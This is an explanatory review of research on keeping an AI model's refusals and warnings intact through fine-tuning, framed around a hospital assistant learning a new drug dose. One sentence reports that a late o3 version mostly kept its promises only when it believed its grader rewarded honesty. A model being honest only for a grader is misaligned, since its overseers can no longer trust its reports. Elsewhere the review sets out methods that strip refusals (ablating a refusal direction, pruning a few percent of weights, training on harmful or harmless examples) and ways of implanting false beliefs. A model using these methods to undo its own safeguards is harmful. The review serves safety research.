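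One of the 24 false claims was that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. Asking for the temperature would show only whether the model could repeat the claim, so the researchers also asked it to program a smart oven, discuss safety in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. AlphaEdit did poorly on such tasks, often implanting one aspect of a claim without changing what followed from it. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, because the researchers had to break each detailed description into single-sentence edits.

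Models given the claims in a prompt used them but often gave them up when challenged. Models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept them, even when told that their recent training included something false or when another model argued against them for four turns. The main exception was blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell true statements from false ones. In models trained on synthetic documents, the probes usually classified the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false. A stricter probe on a smaller model could still pick out most of the implanted falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones.

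This is a problem for facts-only updates. The hospital's assistant has to use the new dose when it checks a prescription or works out a month's supply, and AlphaEdit seems unlikely to teach the dose well enough for that. Training on synthetic documents probably would, since a plausible new guideline is the kind of claim they implant best. But this takes tens of thousands of documents, which bring back the tone, explanations and descriptions of conduct that a single edit leaves out.

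## Measurements of where safety behaviour sits in a network

No matter how the hospital's assistant learns the new dose, a developer could protect its safety behaviour by not changing the weights that produce it. This would work only if those weights are few enough to find and the assistant can learn the dose without them. Researchers have good evidence that refusals depend on a fairly small part of a network, but much less evidence that models can learn other things without using that part.

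### A single direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusals in the activations of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the activations for each group at a particular layer and position in the text. The difference between the averages is a direction in the space of activations:

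r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

They calculated the direction r for many layers and positions and kept the one with the cleanest effect on refusals. When they removed that direction from a model's activations, the model answered harmful requests that it normally refused. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

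Removing the direction had little effect on general ability. Llama-3 70B's score went from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K. But accuracy on TruthfulQA fell consistently across models, by 2.3 points in Llama-3 70B. Arditi and colleagues point out that some TruthfulQA questions, about conspiracies and stereotypes, come close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

This result does not show which weights a developer should protect, because r is a direction in the activations and weights in many layers contribute to it. It is also unclear what r represents. Arditi and colleagues say it could stand for "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

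Later work found more than one such direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from requests for help with a crime to questions too vague to answer. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Whichever direction was added, the model refused more requests, with a similar balance between harmful and harmless ones. The choice mainly affected how the model phrased its refusals. Removing the safety direction had a narrower effect, as models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests that were vague or beyond their abilities.

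### Removing a few percent of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched the weights themselves, in two sizes of Llama-2-chat. They estimated how much each weight matters for a set of answers:

importance = |weight × gradient|.

The gradient is the rate at which the model's prediction error changes with that weight, so multiplying it by the weight approximates the effect of setting the weight to zero. Wei and colleagues calculated two scores for each weight, one from refusals of harmful requests and one from answers to ordinary instructions. They then picked the weights that scored high for refusals but not for ordinary instructions.

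Removing the selected weights, less than 3% of the total, raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%. Average accuracy on six language tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 before. Guessing would score about 0.38 on these tests, so the loss of ability could be substantial, though it was much smaller than the loss of refusals.

The 3% result depends heavily on leaving out the weights that refusals share with other abilities. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that mattered most for refusals, including the shared ones, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to about 0.35, no better than guessing. Removing only the most important direction for refusals, out of 4,096, cut it to 0.38. This makes sense because a model has to understand a request for help with fraud before it can refuse it. The weights that refusals rely on most are therefore also essential for ordinary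 language. The 3% are weights that matter for refusals but matter less for anything else the researchers measured.

### Testing the directions of safety training

Some methods for confining updates assume that the directions in which safety training moved the weights are directions for safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this assumption in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted the weights of the pretrained model, W₀, from those of the released, aligned model, W_A:

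Δ_A = W_A − W₀.

They split each matrix of differences into simple patterns, ranked by strength, and collected the output directions of the k strongest as the columns of a matrix U. Two projections then divide any later update Δ:

P = UUᵀ and P⊥ = I − P.

PΔ is the part of the update Δ that lies in the main directions of alignment, and P⊥Δ is the rest. If the only main direction is (1, 0), for example, an update of (3, 4) splits into PΔ = (3, 0) and P⊥Δ = (0, 4). Ponkshe and colleagues call an update's squared length its energy, so PΔ has 9/25, or 36%, of the energy in this example.

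For comparison, they repeated the tests with directions picked at random from the alignment update and with directions from a random matrix. They also ran the tests on models they had trained only on safe answers, in case ordinary alignment mixes safety with too much else.

Researchers first trained the aligned models on either 20,000 math problems or 4,000 harmful questions and answers. For both kinds of training, the share of energy in the main directions grew in proportion to the number of directions, and was the same for random directions. If the main directions were specific to safety, harmful training should have put a larger share of its energy into them than math training did.

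The main directions had more influence on behaviour. Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of an update that lay in a quarter of the directions. They then measured math accuracy after math training, and harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, after harmful training. The table shows the results.

| Model and measure | Before training | Random quarter kept | Main quarter kept | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
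| Qwen-2.5 1.5B, math accuracy | 47% | 50% | 53% | 61% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B, harmfulness | 1.55 | 1.66 | 1.80 | 2.09 |
| Llama-3.2 1B, math accuracy | 13% | 16% | 21% | 36% |
| Llama-3.2 1B, harmfulness | 2.80 | 3.11 | 3.29 | 4.07 |
| Llama-2 7B, math accuracy | 20% | 23% | 24% | 30% |
| Llama-2 7B, harmfulness | 1.74 | 1.91 | 2.34 | 3.41 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions amplify useful and harmful learning alike, because they are the directions in which a model responds most to training. The two smaller models in the table fit that conclusion well, but Llama-2 7B fits it less well. In that model, the main directions carried far more of the harmful learning than random ones did but hardly any more of the math learning, so they may be partly specific to safety.

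Ponkshe and colleagues also tested whether removing these directions makes an update safer, which would matter more to a developer. They mixed harmful examples into the math problems, trained the aligned models on the mixture, and applied only P⊥Δ. Harmfulness and math accuracy fell together as they removed more directions. Removing the main directions reduced harmfulness about as fast as removing random ones, but lowered math accuracy more. Removing directions from one layer at a time did not reduce harmfulness separately from math accuracy either.

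Perhaps safety has a subspace that the alignment update doesn't reveal. Harmful training and alignment push a model's refusals in opposite ways, so if such a subspace existed, both should move the weights within it. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared the main directions of three updates (math, harmful and alignment) in pairs:

overlap = ‖QᵥᵀQ_w‖² / min(kᵥ, k_w).

The columns of Qᵥ and Q_w are the main directions of the two updates, kᵥ and k_w are the numbers of those directions, and ‖·‖² is again the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 0 if the two sets of directions are at right angles and 1 if one set lies within the other. The overlap between harmful training and alignment was never the highest of the three pairs in any layer of any model. The highest was between harmful training and math in the main comparison, and between safety training and math for models trained only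 on safe answers.

All the overlaps were above chance, but that alone is weak evidence that anything is shared. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, found that training updates are much more concentrated than random matrices whatever the model learns from, even text with its words scrambled.

The measure also ignores which way an update moves along a direction. Altaf trained one model on real preference labels and another on labels with half swapped at random. The two updates had nearly the same shape, and only a comparison that included sign could distinguish them. Training on math and training on harmful data could likewise use the same directions but affect refusals quite differently. A safeguard that blocks those directions would still obstruct both.

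Finally, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the models' activations on 5,000 prompts from each of three collections, one of math problems and two of harmful text. The main directions of activation for the two harmful collections did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for math.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding of a single refusal direction, because the two studies looked for different things. Harmful and harmless prompts can share nearly all their main directions of activity and still differ slightly, but reliably, along one more. Arditi and colleagues searched for that kind of difference, which a comparison of the strongest directions could miss. Ponkshe and colleagues also consider the results compatible. In their view, a direction that controls refusals in one version of a model need not be specific to safety, or stay the same when the model is trained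 further.

### How sensitive refusals are to small changes

Guo and colleagues, who showed that 100 harmless examples can undo a model's refusals, measured which small changes to the weights would affect refusals most. They used Fisher information, a measure of how strongly a small change in each weight direction alters the model's output probabilities. For each block of weights, they estimated

F = (1/N) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ,

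where gᵢ is the gradient of the log probability of the desired answer to prompt i. They used refusals of 100 harmful requests for safety, and correct answers to 100 science questions for general ability. The eigenvalues of F give the sensitivity along different directions. If one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, the answers depend mostly on one direction.

Suppose a model has two weights and N is 2. If both gradients are (2, 0), then F = [4 0; 0 0], and the top direction accounts for all the sensitivity. If the gradients are instead (2, 0) and (0, 2), then F = [2 0; 0 2], and the top direction accounts for only half.

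Sensitivity was compared across the 64 strongest directions in each block. Before any added safety training, the top direction's share of that sensitivity was 0.491 for refusals and 0.271 for science answers. The gap was widest near the end of the network, where the top direction's share in one layer was 0.718 for refusals and 0.223 for science. Refusals therefore appear to depend on fewer directions than scientific knowledge does.

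Part of the gap may come from the similarity of refusals to one another rather than from anything to do with safety. Refusals often even open with the same apology, while answers to science questions differ. Similar answers tend to produce similar gradients, which make F more concentrated, as in the two-weight example. A fairer comparison would use a harmless task in which the model always gives much the same answer.

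Guo and colleagues then tracked the largest eigenvalue, which they call sharpness, through training. Further safety training cut sharpness to about a hundredth of its earlier value in most layers. After the model trained on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples, sharpness kept falling in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in part of the last layer. In a model trained on science questions and then on the same 100 examples, the corresponding rise for science answers was only 1.2-fold. Guo and colleagues conclude that harmless training disturbs a late step that turns recognition of harm into refusal.

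The rise in sharpness could also be a result of the lost refusals. The gradient for an answer is close to zero when the model is nearly certain to give that answer, and it usually grows as the answer becomes less likely. A model that has stopped refusing will therefore tend to have larger gradients for refusals, whatever made it stop. The 11.2-fold rise shows where the change is most visible, but it does not establish that sharpness made the model stop refusing.

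### A refusal signal that loses out

To see what happens inside the damaged model, Guo and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens. It takes the activations after each layer and converts them into scores for possible next words, as if the network ended there. For the first word of the reply, they calculated

margin = highest score of a refusal word − highest score of a compliance word.

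In the safety-trained model, the margin became positive towards the end of the network, so the model refused. After the 100 Alpaca examples, the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores of compliance words rose earlier and went higher, so the margin never became positive. A stronger signal to comply overrode the refusal signal but did not remove it, which fits the earlier finding that an apology at the start of the reply, or ten safety examples, could restore refusals.

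Guo and colleagues tested the cause by patching, which means copying activations from one model into another while both process the same prompt. They measured how far each patch closed the gap between the two models:

effect = (patched margin − original margin) / (donor margin − original margin).

Copying the last layer's activations from the safety-trained model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. Copying the damaged model's last-layer activations into the safety-trained model made the latter's margin negative.

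The patching result is weak evidence of where the damage is, because after the last layer a model only rescales its activations and converts them into word scores. Copying those activations copies nearly the whole answer, so the patch would have worked almost as well if the damage had been in an early layer. The logit lens is better evidence that the refusal signal survives, but neither test proves that the problem starts in the last layer.

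### Middle layers and last layers

Other evidence points to the middle of the network. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. Their largest test used 100 harmful requests that the first model refused and the second answered. Copying all the feed-forward weights made the second model refuse 61 of them. Copying the attention weights, which control how information moves between words, made it refuse only 8.

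The best group of four layers to copy was 8 to 11, out of 28, and it was also the best starting point in a second pair of models. Copying it alone produced only 13 refusals, though, which is too few to conclude that refusal is located there. The effects of the groups were also not additive, since copying six of the seven groups gave 64 refusals and copying all seven gave 61.

In contrast, *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) found that safety signals concentrate in the late layers of three models across eight languages. Both findings can be right if weights in the middle of the network help the model recognise harm and later layers turn that recognition into words. Zong and colleagues also started with a model that lacked refusals and added them, while Guo and colleagues studied how a model loses them. A developer who wants to freeze the "safety layers" could therefore choose different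 layers depending on which study they follow.

### Concentrated is not the same as separate

A behaviour is concentrated if it depends on only a few directions in the weights, and separate if other things worth learning don't depend on those directions. The findings of Ponkshe and colleagues and of Guo and colleagues don't seem to conflict when these two properties are distinguished.

Refusal can be concentrated in a single weight without being separate from the knowledge an update teaches. Suppose a model has two weights, which an update changes by a and b, and its tendency to refuse changes by 10a, so it depends only on the first weight. If knowledge of the new dose improves by a + b, the developer can hold a at zero and teach the dose through b alone. If it improves only with a, any update that teaches the dose also changes refusals.

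Guo and colleagues measured how sensitive refusals are to small changes in a particular version of a model, which is something like the 10 in this example. Even if the top direction accounts for a large share of that sensitivity, science answers may or may not depend on the same direction. Ponkshe and colleagues measured where training had moved the weights, and found that useful and harmful training moved them in overlapping directions. These may not be the directions to which refusals are most sensitive, because how far training moves the weights doesn't determine how much refusals change.

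The results on weight removal suggest an answer between the two cases. Wei and colleagues found weights that matter much more for refusals than for ordinary language, but the weights that matter most for refusals also matter for ordinary language. The feed-forward parts of the network had less of this overlap than the attention parts, so they may be the better place to look for separation. Even so, copying feed-forward weights can transfer undesirable refusals along with desirable ones. When Zong and colleagues did this, the model also refused 33 of 100 harmless requests.

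Ponkshe and colleagues tested only linear subspaces, so they have not ruled out a more complicated boundary between safety and other learning. They also tested math, which has little to do with safety. The hospital's dosing guideline covers the subject the assistant learned to be cautious about, so it could well overlap with refusals more than math does.

### Values other than refusal

These studies measure refusals and harmful answers, not a model's honesty, political leanings or willingness to contradict a deluded user. In preliminary tests, Arditi and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction did not seem to change a model's personality outside refusals. If so, the rest of its character depends on something else, and a safeguard built around that direction may not protect traits such as honesty.

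Recognizing harm seems to be distinct from refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for the two. A model tricked into answering a harmful request could still represent the request as harmful.

Refusal may also be easier to locate than most values, because it usually shows at the start of a reply. Guo and colleagues measured their margin at the first word, and Arditi and colleagues computed their refusal direction from the activations just before it. But the hospital assistant's warning to patients that the higher dose requires supervision may come anywhere in a long answer and in many different wordings, which makes the weights behind it much harder to find.

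## Mathematical results on updates that avoid safety-sensitive weights

Even if researchers found the weights behind the assistant's refusals and warnings, a developer would still want proof that an update won't change them. Theoretical work shows that ordinary training can drift into safety-sensitive directions even when it starts at right angles to them. But researchers can compute a region of weights in which a chosen property provably holds, and keep every update inside it. So far they have done this only for small networks and simple properties.

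### Why a random update should miss

Suppose a model has n weights and its safety depends on a subspace of d dimensions. A random update Δ has no preferred direction, so each of the n perpendicular directions gets an average of 1/n of its squared length. The share that falls in the sensitive subspace is therefore about

‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖² ≈ d/n.

If a model has 8 billion weights (n) and 8,000 sensitive dimensions (d), a random update has on average one millionth of its squared length in the sensitive dimensions, or about one thousandth of its length. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves that large departures from d/n become exponentially unlikely as d grows. If training updates behave like random ones, training a model on an unrelated subject should almost never affect its refusals.

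The estimate assumes that the total length of the update is fixed. If noise shifts every weight by about σ, the part inside the subspace has a squared length of about dσ², however many other weights the model has. Large enough random changes can therefore do damage. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) reports that safety training can fail under simple weight noise or when developers store the weights less precisely.

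A more basic problem is that training updates aren't random. They change the weights in the direction that reduces error on the training data fastest, and the experiments with harmless data show that this often weakens refusals. Springer and colleagues use the random case only as a baseline, then try to explain why real training differs from it.

### Safety loss near the released model

Springer and colleagues treat alignment as a set of skills, such as refusing harmful requests or giving accurate medical advice. Each skill has its own prompts and ideal answers. They measure the alignment lost in an update as the average drop in the log probability of those answers.

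They assume that the released model is already optimal, so that its probabilities match the ideal ones exactly. No small update can then improve the skill, which means the loss has no first-order part. For small updates it is approximately

loss ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ,

where F is the Fisher information for that skill. If F = [100 0; 0 0], changing the first weight by 0.1 costs ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5, and changing the second costs nothing. A loss of 0.5 means that the ideal answers have fallen to about 61% of their former probability, taking a geometric average. The sensitive subspace consists of the d directions with the largest eigenvalues of F.

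If the fine-tuning gradient already points partly into this subspace, the damage starts at once. Drift, meaning movement into the subspace, grows in proportion to training time t, and the loss grows with t². The hospital's new dose examples, which contradict the assistant's old warnings, could easily produce such a gradient.

### How training bends into sensitive directions

Springer and colleagues call their explanation the Alignment Instability Condition, which has three requirements. The first is low-rank sensitivity, meaning that a few directions account for nearly all the curvature in F and each has an eigenvalue of at least λ. The second is initial orthogonality, meaning that the fine-tuning gradient starts nearly at right angles to those directions. The third is curvature coupling, meaning that the gradient turns towards those directions at a rate of at least γ as training moves the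 model.

For a short time t, the model's movement is approximately

θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −tg + ½t²Hg.

Here θ is the list of weights, g is the gradient at the start, and H holds the second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. The term −tg is the movement in the starting direction, which is harmless when g is orthogonal to the sensitive subspace. The term ½t²Hg arises because the gradient changes direction as the weights move, and it can point into that subspace even when g doesn't.

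A hypothetical model with two weights shows how training can come to change a safety-sensitive weight that it doesn't change at first. Weight a controls the dose that the assistant states, weight b controls how readily it omits warnings, and both start at zero. The fine-tuning loss is −a − γab, with γ = 0.002. At the start, only a change in a reduces this loss, so training doesn't change b. Once a has grown, raising b also reduces the loss, perhaps because the training answers state the new dose without a warning. After time t, a is about t and b is about ½γt². If the safety loss has curvature λ = 100 along b, it is ½λb², or about 0.00005t⁴.

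| Training time t | Drift in b | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0008 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.03125 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Ten times as much training does 10,000 times as much damage. A developer who tested the model only occasionally might see no change and then what looks like a sudden collapse. Springer and colleagues state the general result as a lower bound, with drift growing at least as fast as γt² and loss at least as fast as λγ²t⁴. (In their formal theorem, γ already includes the curvature, so λ does not appear separately.)

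For plain gradient descent, t is roughly the number of steps times the learning rate. If the law held, halving the learning rate for the same number of steps would cut the damage to a sixteenth. That is consistent with the finding by Kim and colleagues that gentler settings preserve refusals, but so are many other explanations.

### Assumptions behind the quartic law

No real model is optimal on every alignment skill, but Springer and colleagues show that a weaker assumption is enough: the loss is at least the quadratic form minus a small error. However, that error can grow with the cube of the distance the model has moved, and so with t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. In the example above, an error of 0.001t³ would be 20 times the predicted loss at t = 1, and the predicted loss would exceed it only after t = 20. The proof therefore establishes quartic growth only where the error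 happens to be small. By the time t is large enough for the predicted loss to exceed the error, the local approximation may no longer hold.

The paper calls the loss of alignment "structurally inevitable", but this applies only to models and tasks that meet the condition. Curvature coupling is an assumption, and Springer and colleagues did not measure γ because the second derivatives would require too much computation. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) gives a more hopeful result. It identifies settings in which forgetting under plain gradient descent can be made arbitrarily small without special protection.

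The theorem also describes unconstrained training. In the two-weight example, a developer can prevent the drift by resetting b to zero after every step. Springer and colleagues are right that an update can look safe at the first step and later become harmful. They go too far in concluding that existing projection methods must fail, because a projection applied at every step stops the model from drifting into a fixed subspace. The remaining danger is that the sensitive directions change as the model learns, leaving the developer protecting the wrong ones.

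### Evidence from trained models

Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They estimated F from 100 safe answers and found that its eigenvalues fell off sharply, as low-rank sensitivity requires. Some of this drop is automatic, because an estimate from 100 answers has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues out of 4,096.

They then trained the models on seven datasets and calculated the overlap, ΔᵀFΔ, for each update. With all weights trainable, Llama's average harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.11 to between 1.38 and 1.77 after training on three ordinary datasets. It reached 3.65 to 3.82 after training on risky financial advice, bad medical advice, or a set of Alpaca examples that other researchers had selected for their harmful effect. Openly harmful data raised it to 4.51. The overlap generally separated the ordinary datasets from the damaging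 ones, but it did not identify the selected Alpaca examples as damaging.

With LoRA, overlap and harm had no clear relationship. Two of the LoRA Llama models, trained on dialogue summaries and math problems, scored 1.10, slightly better than the original. These tests support the idea that movement along sensitive directions does damage, at least when all the weights can change. They don't test whether curvature caused the movement or whether the loss grows with t⁴. Calculating the overlap score also requires the trained model's weights, so a developer could use it as a warning before release but not before training.

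Guo and colleagues also found that refusals are sensitive to few directions, but they did not find that those directions are sharply curved. They measured a hundredfold drop in curvature after added safety training, which in the worked example would reduce λ from 100 to 1 and the loss at t = 10 from 0.5 to 0.005. Yet 100 harmless examples were still enough to break the refusals of a model with this lower curvature.

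One possible reason is that there is little curvature to measure when a model is nearly certain to refuse. If the ideal answer is always the same refusal, assuming the model is optimal makes sharp curvature less plausible. The quadratic form may then be accurate only close to the released model, and training with a high learning rate may move the model outside that region.

Guo and colleagues also tried a form of training that favours flat regions of the fine-tuning loss. For the Qwen model with the most safety training, this lowered the attack success rate after training on 100 harmless examples from 67.5% to 24.5%. For the Llama model with 256 added safety examples, the rate fell only from 85.7% to 77.6%. Curvature may well matter, but these runs also used smaller batches, so they are weak evidence for any particular explanation of how it does.

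### Exact and approximate protection

A stricter condition on the update does give a guarantee. Cosentino (2026), in *PLATE*, considers updates that satisfy

ΔW · h = 0

in every layer, for the activations h that each old input produces there. The first layer's output then stays the same, so the second layer receives the same input as before, and so on through the network. The model's answers to the old inputs don't change at all, however large the update is. AlphaEdit uses the same principle for a sample of facts in the layers it edits. The hospital would have to apply it to every request whose answer should stay the same, and if those requests used every direction in the activations, the assistant could learn nothing.

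In practice, protection is approximate. Let ε be the largest first-order change in the model's outputs on old inputs that an allowed update of length 1 can cause. Cosentino proves that for short updates of length ρ, the worst possible increase in the old loss lies roughly between cε²ρ² and Cε²ρ², where c and C depend on the model and the loss. Halving ε therefore cuts the worst-case increase to about a quarter. The lower bound shows that some allowed update direction is damaging, but training may never move the weights in that direction.

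Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that constraining weights can't be enough, because a layer's output also depends on its input:

Δ(Wh) ≈ W · Δh + ΔW · h.

Here Δh is the change in the input, and the first term remains even when the layer's own weights are frozen. This is a good argument against relying on a few frozen layers to preserve refusals. But for a given prompt, a layer's input can change only if weights in earlier layers have changed, so the argument doesn't apply to Cosentino's exact condition, which covers every layer.

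### Certifying a region of weights

In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) choose a property, such as accuracy on an old task, and set a minimum standard for it. They then look for a region around the current weights in which every model meets that standard, so they don't have to predict the path of training. In their experiments, the region is a box that gives each weight a lower and an upper limit.

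A box contains infinitely many models, so the researchers use interval bound propagation to check them all together. If one unit multiplies an input of 3 by a weight between 1.9 and 2.1 and then subtracts 1, its output must lie between 4.7 and 5.3. The next layer takes that range as its input, and the calculation continues until every possible answer has a range of scores. If the score for "refuse" lies between 4.7 and 5.3 and the score for "comply" lies between 3.0 and 4.5, every model in the box refuses.

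If "comply" could reach 4.9, the method would count the example as a failure, even if no single model in the box gave both 4.7 for "refuse" and 4.9 for "comply". The certificate can therefore understate how safe the models in the box are, but it never overstates it.

A larger box leaves more room for learning, so the search tries to maximise

size of box + μ(δ − worst-case error).

Here δ is the permitted error and μ is a penalty that rises when the worst-case error exceeds δ. The search uses a smooth substitute for accuracy, and the researchers then check the finished box against actual accuracy. They found that the largest boxes weren't the most useful, because as the search went on, it widened the limits on weights that hardly affected the output and kept tight limits on those the next task needed. They therefore save several boxes during the search and choose among them when the next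 task arrives.

The developer keeps an update inside the box by resetting any weight that leaves it to the nearest limit. If a weight has limits of 0.8 and 1.3 and training moves it to 1.5, the developer sets it back to 1.3. This works with any training method and any data, including data from an attacker. The guarantee holds whatever the curvature of the fine-tuning loss, because the proof covers every point in the box, not just the points along one training path. To protect several tasks, the developer keeps the weights within the region where all the tasks' boxes overlap, so the space for learning shrinks as tasks are added.

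### What the guarantee covers and costs

Developers can check the property only on a sample. For an error rate, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to add a safety margin of

√(ln(1/β) / 2N),

where N is the number of examples and β is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With 1,000 examples and β = 0.05, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. A worst-case error of 5% on the sample then guarantees an error of at most 8.9% on the kind of case from which the sample came. With 10,000 examples, the guaranteed figure is 6.2%.

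The guarantee requires that the examples be random draws from the relevant cases and, strictly speaking, that none of them helped to choose the box. An attacker's unusual requests may fall outside those cases. The guarantee also applies only to the average, so if questions about lethal doses were rare, the assistant could answer all of them badly and still stay below 8.9%.

The networks in these experiments were small. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified a whole network only for recognising handwritten digits, with two convolutional layers and one dense layer. For photographs, they updated only the final classifier of a larger network. In the language tests, they certified a single linear layer that used frozen text representations from models by OpenAI and other companies to label text as hateful or judge its sentiment. These classifiers kept useful minimum accuracies on their original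 data while learning from new datasets, sometimes with a small loss on the new task. They did not certify the weights of any model that writes answers.

The method added little computing time at this scale. Learning two tasks from the digit test took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training. A bigger problem was that the method could severely limit learning. In the hardest version of the test, a model confined to an ordinary box reached only 20% accuracy on the second task. When the researchers used a sample of that task's data to decide which weights to leave free, accuracy rose to 73%, though it varied widely between runs. The hospital could do this for a guideline it already has, but not for whatever its staff will teach the assistant next year.

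Larger models are harder to certify because the calculated ranges widen from layer to layer. To keep the final ranges narrow enough, the search may allow almost no change to the weights in early layers. Certifying a deep language model could then mean freezing most of it. *InTAct* (2025) also criticises limits on individual weights as computationally demanding, and restricts changes in activations instead.

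### A certified property is not a value

A certificate can rule out the loss of a specified behaviour, but it does not cover behaviour outside that specification. In *SafeAdapt*, for example, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) applied the box method to agents that move around small grids. They listed every position where a move could lead to harm, together with the safe moves. In Frozen Lake, where the danger is falling through holes in the ice, an agent learned one layout and then another. After ordinary training on the second layout, the agent avoided unsafe moves on the first in only 10% of runs on average, and it never reached the goal on that layout. The certified agent avoided unsafe moves on the first layout in every run and learned the second just as well.

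In another game, agents collected good apples and avoided poisoned ones. The certified agent never chose a listed unsafe move on the original task, but its average reward there fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as after ordinary training. The certificate covered only the avoidance of poisoned apples.

An assistant's values are much harder to specify than a list of dangerous squares. A developer might certify that replies to a certain population of harmful requests begin with a refusal word, but the rest of the reply could still be harmful. Certifying that patients at home receive a warning would require an automatic judge of free text, and the judge's mistakes would become part of the certified property. Even a perfect certificate of honest answers in one setting would not show why the model was honest. The late version of o3, for example, mostly kept its promises only when it believed its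 grader rewarded honesty.

The box may also contain no model that knows the new dose. Anisimov and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't guarantee a good solution to the new task inside this certified region. If the model fails to learn the dose there, that wouldn't prove that the dose conflicts with the assistant's warnings, because the method excludes many safe models that it can't certify.

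## Tests of freezing the layers that matter for safety

Freezing the layers that seem to matter most for refusals is the simplest proposed safeguard, and unlike certified boxes of weights, it is practical for language models with billions of parameters. Early tests were encouraging. Later tests found that freezing helps when the training data contains a few harmful examples, but that with more of them, training removes refusals by changing the unfrozen layers.

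### How SPPFT finds and freezes safety layers

The best-known version is Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT). *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) developed it on four small open chat models. The researchers first recorded each layer's activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model replies. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the activations for two ordinary requests, and between those for an ordinary request and a malicious one. A gap between the two similarities opened in the middle layers. No such gap appeared in versions of the models without safety training.

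The gap gives only a rough location. To find where the band starts and ends, the researchers measure how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound alarming, such as "How to kill the process?", a question about computers. They multiply the weights in a candidate band by a number above 1, which makes these mistaken refusals more common, and then extend the band one layer at a time. The refusals rise when the added layer matters for safety and fall when it doesn't. Baek's seminar slides on the paper give the final bands as layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B, 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7B, 6 to 11 in Gemma-2B and 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini.

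During training, SPPFT blocks the gradients in the band, so those weights stay fixed while the rest of the network learns. Li, Yao and colleagues reported that this preserved much of the models' safety, and that it performed similarly to full fine-tuning on the new task with less computation. Baek points out that they tested few models, used a small private dataset of 721 items and did not try strong jailbreak attacks.

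A good result from freezing does not confirm that the researchers found the right layers. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) froze the bottom six layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat, which barely overlap with its supposed safety band, and trained the model on ten examples meant to give it a new identity. The jailbreak rate was 1.15%, compared with 79.61% when only three layers were frozen and 99.80% when none were. Freezing smaller parts has worked less well. According to *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026), Wei and colleagues found that freezing the neurons they had identified as critical for safety did not generally stop later fine-tuning from undoing the model's safety.

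### What survives in a damaged model

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) put freezing to a much harsher test in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They trained six open chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on up to 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The models refused 91% to 100% of AdvBench requests before this training, and none refused more than 6% after 100 examples.

They first checked whether the damaged models could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They trained a probe to do this on the original model's activations, then applied it unchanged to the damaged model. Given a random harmful prompt and a random harmless one, the probe scored the harmful one higher 75% to 99.5% of the time, depending on the model and layer. Guessing would give 50%. A classifier that used only the words in the prompts scored about 84%, and the probe beat it in 67 of 72 cases.

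The models had most of this ability before safety training. New probes scored 91% to 94% in three models without safety training and 95% to 98% in the aligned versions of the same models. This qualifies the earlier finding that a gap appears only after alignment. The information was probably present before alignment but too weak to show up in an overall comparison of activations.

The damage also shifted the probe's scores as a whole. In 49 of the 72 cases, the cut-off that had worked in the original model classified at most 60% of prompts correctly. Resetting the cut-off using harmless prompts helped somewhat, raising average accuracy on new prompts in Llama-3.1-8B from 60% to 71%. A developer might use such a probe to flag harmful requests, but it would not make the model refuse them.

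### Where clean activations restore refusals

Lee and colleagues then used patching to locate the damage. They copied all of the original model's activations at one layer into the damaged model, for the prompt and for each new piece of the reply. The layers above kept their damaged weights.

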